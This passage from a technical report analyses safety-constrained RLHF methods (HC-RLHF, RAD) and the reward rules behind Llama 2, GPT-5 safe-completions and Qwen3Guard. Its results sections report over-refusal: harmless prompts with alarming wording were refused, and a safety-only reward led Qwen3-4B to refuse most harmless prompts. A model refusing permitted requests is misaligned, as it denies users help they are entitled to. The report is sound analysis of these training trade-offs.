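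If the batch is the 128 responses that the four GPUs process together, K is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 10 and τ = 0, the training target is therefore an average cost of −5, although −0.2 would be enough to pass the test. In practice, HC-RLHF trains against a much lower threshold than its users specify.

The standard deviation also changes how heavily each response's cost is penalized. In the published training rule, an extra unit of cost lowers a response's score by λ · (1 + K · z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the response's cost exceeds the average. With K = 0.5, the penalty per unit of cost is 2λ for a response two standard deviations above the average and zero for one two standard deviations below it. If a response's cost is further below the average than that, reducing it more lowers the score. HC-RLHF therefore partly discourages the extremely cautious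 responses that can offset harmful ones under Safe RLHF.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average learned cost over prompts like those in the test, so it doesn't mean that 90% of responses are safe. With the earlier costs of +5 for every harmful response and −4 for every harmless one, a model could give harmful responses 43% of the time at τ = 0 and still pass the test. The stricter training constraint would allow about 23%. In their later paper on LARA, Chittepu and colleagues say that HC-RLHF replaces the expectation constraint with a high-confidence guarantee, but the guarantee is still about an expectation.

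The proof assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed. This is a reasonable approximation for 4,000 responses unless rare, extreme costs make up much of the average, as they can in control tasks. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses would be missing from the test set about two-thirds of the time. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution but requires known upper and lower limits on costs. If costs run from −30 to +30, its margin is about 1.0 instead of 0.2.

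The guarantee also depends on the prompts staying the same. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it can weaken if users rephrase requests to avoid detection or if harmful prompts become more common.

The guarantee comes from the safety test alone, so developers could run the same test on a model trained with Safe RLHF. The guarantee also covers only one attempt. If a developer keeps training new candidates until one passes, and each is just over the limit, the chance that at least one of the first ten passes is about 65%, even with fresh test data each time.

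### The failure probability as a second threshold

Developers who use HC-RLHF have to choose δ as well as τ. The table shows the margin that the safety test adds to the average cost when the standard deviation is 10.

| Permitted failure probability δ | Margin with 100 test responses | Margin with 4,000 test responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 1.66 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 2.36 | 0.37 |
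| 0.1% | 3.17 | 0.49 |

With 4,000 responses, lowering the failure probability from 10% to 0.1% tightens the test by only 0.29. Chittepu and colleagues don't explain why they accept a failure rate of one in ten when a much lower rate would make the test only slightly stricter. Still, δ matters less than it seems to, because the failures that the 10% allows are mostly models that barely exceed the limit. A model whose true average is 0.2 above the limit would pass their test only about 0.5% of the time. The choice of τ affects how much harm the returned model does far more than the choice of δ.

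The framework would also let developers set a more useful limit by defining g as the share of harmful responses minus the largest share they are willing to accept. Harmless responses could then no longer offset harmful ones. If none of 4,000 test responses were harmful, developers could conclude with 90% confidence that the true share was below about 0.06%. They would need a reliable way to recognise harmful responses, which HC-RLHF's cost model does not provide because it learns from comparisons without safety labels and so has no meaningful zero point.

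### HC-RLHF's results

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the BeaverTails preferences. To check the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model with τ = 0, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and met the limit on a large held-out dataset.

Thirty successes are just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% at 95% confidence, if the runs are independent. But no candidate failed, so the experiment didn't show the test rejecting an unsafe model. The result mainly shows that the large training margin worked.

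A second experiment compared thresholds on the Llama model, using 72,000 training examples and one run per setting. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF met the first three and missed −9 and −12. Some of this difference is expected because HC-RLHF's target is well below each threshold, while Safe RLHF's target is the threshold itself. A fairer comparison would give Safe RLHF a correspondingly lower target.

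GPT-4o-mini also compared the two methods' responses to 100 test prompts.

| Model and question | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF leads throughout, but by more on helpfulness than on harmlessness. If the models were equally safe, harmlessness gaps at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. A stricter safety limit can only reduce the best achievable reward, so the training algorithm is a likelier source of the helpfulness gain. HC-RLHF uses REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO and needs no critic, and it compares each response with another response to the same prompt.

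### Comparing whole distributions

HC-RLHF makes developers more certain about the average cost of responses, but not about the worst responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAD to control the whole distribution of costs. Its standard is first-order stochastic dominance, which a trained model meets if, for every cost level, its responses are no more likely than the reference model's to exceed that level. Equivalently, each of its cost quantiles is at least as low as the reference model's. A quantile is the cost below which a given share of responses falls, so the 0.9 quantile separates the worst 10% from the rest.

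In this invented example, each model has five equally likely responses, listed from the lowest cost to the highest.

| Model | Costs | Average | Linear weighting | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −4, −2, 0, 3, 8 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Model A | −5, −3, −1, 2, 6 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Model B | −9, −7, −4, 2, 12 | −1.2 | 2.9 | 12 |

Model A meets the dominance standard because each of its costs is lower than the reference cost in the same position. Model B has the lowest average cost but fails because its worst response has a cost of 12, compared with 8 for the reference. If the only requirement were an average cost of at most −1, B would pass and A would fail.

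Under dominance, very safe responses can't make up for a worse tail, as they can in an average. But dominance doesn't make a model safe. Model A still has a positive cost in two cases out of five, as often as the reference model. Dominance also applies to all prompts together, so a model could become more harmful on medical questions and still satisfy it by improving enough on others.

### Spectral risk measures

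The last three columns of the table show spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the cost quantiles. The weights sum to 1 and never decrease as the cost rises. Equal weights give the ordinary average. The linear weighting makes each quantile's weight proportional to its position, so the 0.8 quantile counts twice as much as the 0.4 quantile. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) puts all the weight on the worst responses and averages their cost. The table uses the worst fifth of responses, and RAD's experiments use the worst tenth.

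If a model meets the dominance standard, every spectral risk measure is at least as low as the reference model's, because lower quantiles can't produce a higher weighted average. Without dominance, which model has the lower risk depends on the weights. Model B, for example, is better than the reference by the first two measures and worse by the third.

Other methods emphasise the tail without using stochastic dominance. The method in *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets users request improvements at particular quantiles. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier approach that maximises the average reward of the worst responses instead of all responses.

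### The constraint that RAD uses

Dominance is a yes-or-no condition, which is hard to use in training. RAD replaces it with a number:

average over all quantiles of max(reference cost − trained model's cost, 0) ≥ κ

The margin κ is chosen in advance. Tail-focused versions of RAD give higher quantiles more weight in this average. The constraint adds up the improvements and ignores any quantiles that got worse, so it doesn't guarantee dominance, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, Model A's improvements average 1.2 and Model B's average 3.0. With κ = 2.5, RAD's constraint would reject A, which dominates, and accept B, which doesn't.

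With equal weights, the constraint is also never stricter than a matching limit on the average, because any model whose average cost is at least κ below the reference model's satisfies it. Model B satisfies κ = 2.5 even though its average fell by only 2.2, because the constraint ignores its worse tail. Chittepu and colleagues say that such reversals usually shrink towards zero as training proceeds. If they vanish, the equal-weight version sets the same limit as Safe RLHF with τ equal to the reference average minus κ. Any advantage in the stated limit must therefore come from giving the tail more weight.

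To train against this constraint, RAD uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another at the lowest total transport cost. A transport plan moves each of the trained model's costs to one of the reference model's costs, and only upward moves count towards the total. Matching the costs in order, lowest to lowest and highest to highest, gives the lowest total, which is the sum of the trained model's improvements. The best matching can change abruptly when costs change slightly, which makes it hard to compute useful gradients. RAD therefore adds a term that favours spreading each move over several destinations. The result changes smoothly, and the Sinkhorn algorithm computes it quickly by repeatedly rescaling the plan until its totals match both distributions.

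The gradient then gives each response a bonus for every quantile of the trained model's costs that the response's own cost doesn't exceed. In the CVaR version, only quantiles above 0.9 carry weight, so every response outside the worst tenth gets the same bonus. A careful answer with a cost of −1 would get the same bonus as a refusal with a cost of −4 if both were outside that tenth. This resembles RePO's rectified cost, except that the cut-off shifts with the model's costs instead of staying at zero.

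### RAD's results

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and three random seeds for each. They set κ = 10 and, because the reference model's average cost was about 0, gave Safe RLHF the matching threshold of τ = −10. The table first shows how often responses to BeaverTails test prompts had a cost on the safe side of zero. It then shows how GPT-4o-mini judged the models' responses against Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial prompts not used in training.

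| Method | Safe share (cost model) | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, 0.9 quantile only | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% | 25.5% |
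| RAD, power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The Wang, power and exponential versions all increase the weight gradually towards the highest costs. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than the baselines, but two of the seven versions fall below Safe RLHF. The equal-weight version is about level with Safe RLHF on both tests, as the analysis of the constraint suggests. RAD also uses REINFORCE instead of PPO, so the tie suggests that the change of algorithm didn't matter much for safety. The gains of the CVaR, power and exponential versions are therefore more likely to come from the weights.

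The gains are still modest. Among the versions with a higher safe share than Safe RLHF, only the power and exponential ones lead by more than six points on HarmBench. Results for most versions also vary considerably between seeds. The version that targets only the 0.9 quantile has the lowest safe share but wins the most HarmBench comparisons, so which weighting is safest depends on the test.

Emphasising the tail also has drawbacks. The CVaR version reduced the cost of the worst tenth well below Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher. The reward model rated the CVaR, linear and single-quantile versions less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the other four about equally helpful.

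### A limit relative to the starting model

RAD bases its standard on the reference model's cost distribution, but the researchers still choose κ and the weights. Since 45% of the reference model's responses had a positive cost, dominance alone would have allowed the trained model to be harmful just as often. The margin of 10 accounts for most of the required improvement, and Chittepu and colleagues don't explain why they chose it.

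RAD's limit, like LARA's thresholds, is looser for a developer who starts from a more harmful model. With equal weights and no reversals, a reference average of +8 instead of 0 would raise the limit from −10 to −2. A relative standard suits the insulin example better, because the original doses were already in use as a treatment.

By the ICRL definition, HC-RLHF and RAD both set soft constraints, since individual responses may exceed the limit. HC-RLHF limits the average cost and controls the risk of misjudging it. True dominance would be stricter than an average limit because it restricts every part of the distribution. If the reference model never produced a harmful response, dominance would even be a hard constraint, since the trained model could then never produce one either. RAD's actual constraint is weaker than true dominance because it lets some quantiles get worse.

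### Errors in the cost model

Neither method corrects errors in the cost model's estimates of harm. HC-RLHF's safety test uses the same cost model as its training, so if the model gives a dangerous answer a cost of −3, the test counts that answer as safe. Testing more responses reduces only the sampling error. In the insulin example, by contrast, the simulator measured blood sugar directly.

Like one-shot dualisation, RAD avoids the problem of an arbitrary zero point because its limit is relative to the reference model, but its margin κ still depends on the scale of the costs. Focusing on the tail may also increase the effect of errors in the cost model, since the responses with the highest learned costs may not be the most harmful.

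A safety test can allow for such errors if it includes some human judgments. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a test for whether a model's failure rate is below a limit when an imperfect automatic judge does most of the labelling. People label a small set of responses, which shows how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. The test then adjusts the limit:

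adjusted limit = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × original limit

Suppose the judge detects half of all harmful responses and flags 1% of harmless ones. A 10% limit on harmful responses then becomes a 5.9% limit on flagged responses. A model that is harmful 14% of the time would have about 8% of its responses flagged, so it would fail the adjusted limit but pass the original one. The test lowers the limit further to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With 10,000 automatic labels and human labels for 100 harmful and 400 harmless responses, the limit would be about 4.7% at a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model. Nearly all of this margin comes from the small number of human labels, so collecting more automatic ones would barely help.

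Feng and colleagues tested the method on Safe RLHF data, among other datasets. The method treats human labels as correct, which is a strong assumption when annotators agree on only about four safety labels in five. It also measures how often responses fail, whereas HC-RLHF limits their average cost, so combining the two would require changing HC-RLHF's guarantee.

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns from preferences and limits the probability of returning a policy worse than a chosen starting policy. This guarantee applies to the true reward, which the algorithm never observes. The paper demonstrates the algorithm on simulated control tasks, where researchers can check the true reward, but not on language models.

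## Llama 2 and GPT-5: two scores combined without a multiplier

Most of the methods so far come from academic groups working with small models. Meta and OpenAI also scored helpfulness and safety separately when they trained their publicly released models, Llama 2 and GPT-5. Each company's paper gives a formula that combines a response's two scores into a single reward, and neither paper describes a Lagrange multiplier or a limit on average harm.

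### Llama 2: switching between two scores

Meta's annotators wrote prompts and chose the better of two responses, judging either helpfulness or safety. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that in the safety comparisons, they also labeled which responses were safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

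Meta then trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. Their scores, R_h and R_s, run from 0 to 1, and a high R_s means a safe response, so it points the opposite way from a cost. The combined reward is

R(x, y) = R_s(x, y) if x has a risk tag or R_s(x, y) < 0.15

R(x, y) = R_h(x, y) otherwise

Meta tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The reward is the safety score if the prompt is tagged or the response's safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise, it is the helpfulness score. Meta converted the chosen score back to an unbounded scale with the logit function, which reverses the sigmoid, and rescaled it before subtracting the usual KL penalty. Meta used this formula for PPO, which it added only late in the project. Until then, it had fine-tuned the model on the best of several sampled responses.

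On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 cut-off caught 55% of the unsafe responses (its recall), and 89% of the responses that the safety model scored below it were unsafe (its precision). If the test set had the same mix of labels as the full safety data, 44% of its responses were unsafe. Among 1,000 responses, the cut-off would then catch 242 unsafe ones, miss 198 and wrongly flag about 30 safe ones.

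The cut-off matters only on untagged prompts, where harm is presumably much rarer. If 1% of responses to these prompts were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten flagged responses would be harmless. The error rates may well be lower on everyday questions, but the published precision doesn't apply to them.

The three-response example from the start of the report shows how much the tag affects the best policy. Here the helpfulness model's logit equals the reward, the safety model's logit equals minus the cost, and there is no rescaling. With β = 1, the best policies are as follows.

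| Prompt and cost of the harmful answer | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, cost +5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Untagged, cost +5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Untagged, cost +1.8 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Untagged, cost +1.7 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

On the tagged prompt, the model refuses almost every time because the refusal has the highest safety score and the careful answer gets no reward for being useful. Without the tag, the result is very close to the hard-constraint solution as long as the harmful answer's safety score is below 0.15 (a cost above about +1.7). Just above that score, the harmful answer's share jumps from 4% to 67% because its high helpfulness score now counts in full.

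The rule can also reward a harmful response more than a harmless but unhelpful one. On an untagged prompt, a harmless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a lower reward than a harmful response with a safety score of 0.10.

Meta found that adding adversarial prompts to the RLHF stage raised safety scores from its own reward models and produced fewer very low ones, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same. False refusals increased as Meta added more safety data. They stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". These experiments varied the training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the switching rule.

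### GPT-5: multiplying two grades

OpenAI trained earlier models such as o3 to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. When a user asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, o3 gave the current, battery and wiring, but it refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly.

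Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, grades the response instead. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what a response may contain. The model first learns from example answers that another model wrote with access to the specification. The model being trained can answer in full, give only high-level guidance, or refuse, giving a reason and some alternatives.

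In the reinforcement-learning stage, the reward for each response is

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the specification, both between 0 and 1. A fully compliant response has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and borderline cases fall in between. A response can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives.

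Helpfulness cannot make up for s = 0, but it can make up for a lower s in borderline cases. A response with s = 0.8 and h = 1 gets a reward of 0.8, more than a fully compliant response with h = 0.7. The trade-off is fixed in percentage terms, so a 25% gain in helpfulness cancels a 20% loss in compliance.

With the product, the penalty for harm also depends on how good the safe alternative is. A harmful response gets no reward, and a curt refusal gets almost none. If training includes a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and the reference model gives a harmful response and a refusal equal probability, a refusal with h = 0.1 leaves the best policy giving the harmful response 27% of the time. With a more informative refusal that scores h = 0.6, the share drops to 0.2%. Rewarding indirect helpfulness therefore makes the model safer as well as more pleasant to use.

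In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI writes that safe-completions "maximize helpfulness subject to the safety policy's constraints". This is the language of constrained optimisation, but the published reward has no separate constraint. OpenAI used the method for both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5, according to *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, its shorter public account.

### Safe completions against refusal training

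In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Model graders scored responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic.

GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and 10 points safer on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with illegal acts.

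Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. This is partly because the scale scores some refusals higher than others. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one with useful alternatives can score 3, so a model can gain a point or two while still declining the request.

Human reviewers then compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

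| Comparison and question | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair, judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers' judgments are stronger evidence than the automatic grades, because the automatic graders apply the same kind of policy that the model learned to satisfy. The reviewers still considered about one in ten responses unsafe after safe-completion training.

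The remaining failures were milder. The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. On 620 prompts about biological risks, model graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. One would expect a reward that distinguishes mild violations from serious ones to lower severity, though the o3 comparison can't separate that effect from GPT-5's other improvements.

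Yuan and colleagues' results support grading responses over teaching the model which requests to refuse. They mention Safe RLHF's Lagrangian approach as related work but didn't test it, so their results don't show whether multiplying the two scores works better than using a Lagrange multiplier.

### From annotators to written policies

Llama 2's safety model learned what counted as harmful from human comparisons, and the precision and recall of the 0.15 cut-off were measured against human labels. For GPT-5, the written specification defines a violation. A judge model with access to the specification removes unsafe examples from the first training stage, and a reward model grades compliance in the next. Yuan and colleagues describe human reviewers only in the evaluation and don't explain what data the reward models were trained on.

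A written policy addresses the zero-point problem by stating where the line is, so a network doesn't have to infer it from comparisons. It is also easier to change. OpenAI's old policy on illicit behaviour ruled out anything close to "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. A similar change to a Safe RLHF cost model would require new labels from annotators. The drawback of a written policy is that the company's policy writers draw the line, and a model's reading of their text replaces the judgments of dozens of annotators.

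The industry has only partly made this change. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reward model that learned general quality from human preferences alone, and AI judges that check responses against the company's safety policies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta still trained a safety reward model on expert annotators' comparisons.

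### Rules at other developers

Microsoft AI uses a gate that gives the minimum reward to any response the safety judge finds in breach of policy, whatever its other scores. Otherwise the reward is a weighted mixture. Microsoft AI rejected a plain weighted average after an audit found that the reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke policy. A large enough fixed penalty on the judge's verdict would have the same effect as the gate, so the finding is evidence against moderate weights more than against adding scores.

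*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) demonstrates a similar rule on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The rule caps the reward at −10 for an unsafe response and −5 for a refusal, and otherwise uses a helpfulness score. With a reward for safety alone, the model refused 96.6% of the time in its mode without visible reasoning. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if that rate covers the whole set, the model refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts. The combined rule reduced refusals to 5.3%. A safety classifier rated 98.1% of the resulting responses safe, while a larger language model rated only 86.5% safe.

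Other developers choose which score to use based on the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model and a safety model, and the dataset a query comes from determines which one supplies the reward. This resembles Llama 2's use of prompt tags, but without the cut-off.

Han and colleagues also paired each reward model with its own prompts, but gave the helpfulness and safety objectives fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then added a third objective, the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart emoji. In a live test on Meta's chatbot, the largest weight they tried for this objective increased heart reactions by 28%. The safety score fell even though the safety weight hadn't changed, which can happen with any fixed weight.

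A search for statements from 2025 or 2026 in which a major developer reports using Lagrangian constrained training for safety found none.

### Hard, soft or neither

A single response has no average to limit, so "soft" can only mean what Glazier and colleagues meant by it, that a large enough benefit outweighs a violation. "Hard" then means that no benefit can outweigh a violation. For the trained model, both terms keep their usual meaning.

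| Rule | Single response | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, tagged prompts | Hard, because helpfulness doesn't count | Neither |
| Llama 2, other prompts | Neither, because harm counts only below the cut-off | Neither |
| GPT-5, severe violations | Hard, because the reward is zero | Neither |
| GPT-5, borderline violations | Soft, because helpfulness can outweigh them | Neither |
| Microsoft AI's gate | Hard, because the reward is the minimum | Neither |
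| Qwen3-4B demonstration | Hard, unless a safe response scores below −10 | Neither |

The last column is the same in every row because these rules only change the reward. None limits how often the trained model may respond harmfully, or how much harm it may do on average. But they avoid one weakness of Safe RLHF, since a low average cost never relaxes the penalty on the next harmful response.

Like a finite multiplier, a reward of zero or even −10 still leaves a harmful response with some probability. If every sampled response to a prompt is a severe violation, they all receive the same reward, so a method that compares responses to the same prompt gets no training signal from them. The Qwen researchers removed such prompts from their training data, along with prompts that produced only safe responses. This makes training more efficient, but it discards the prompts on which the model always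 fails and most needs to improve.
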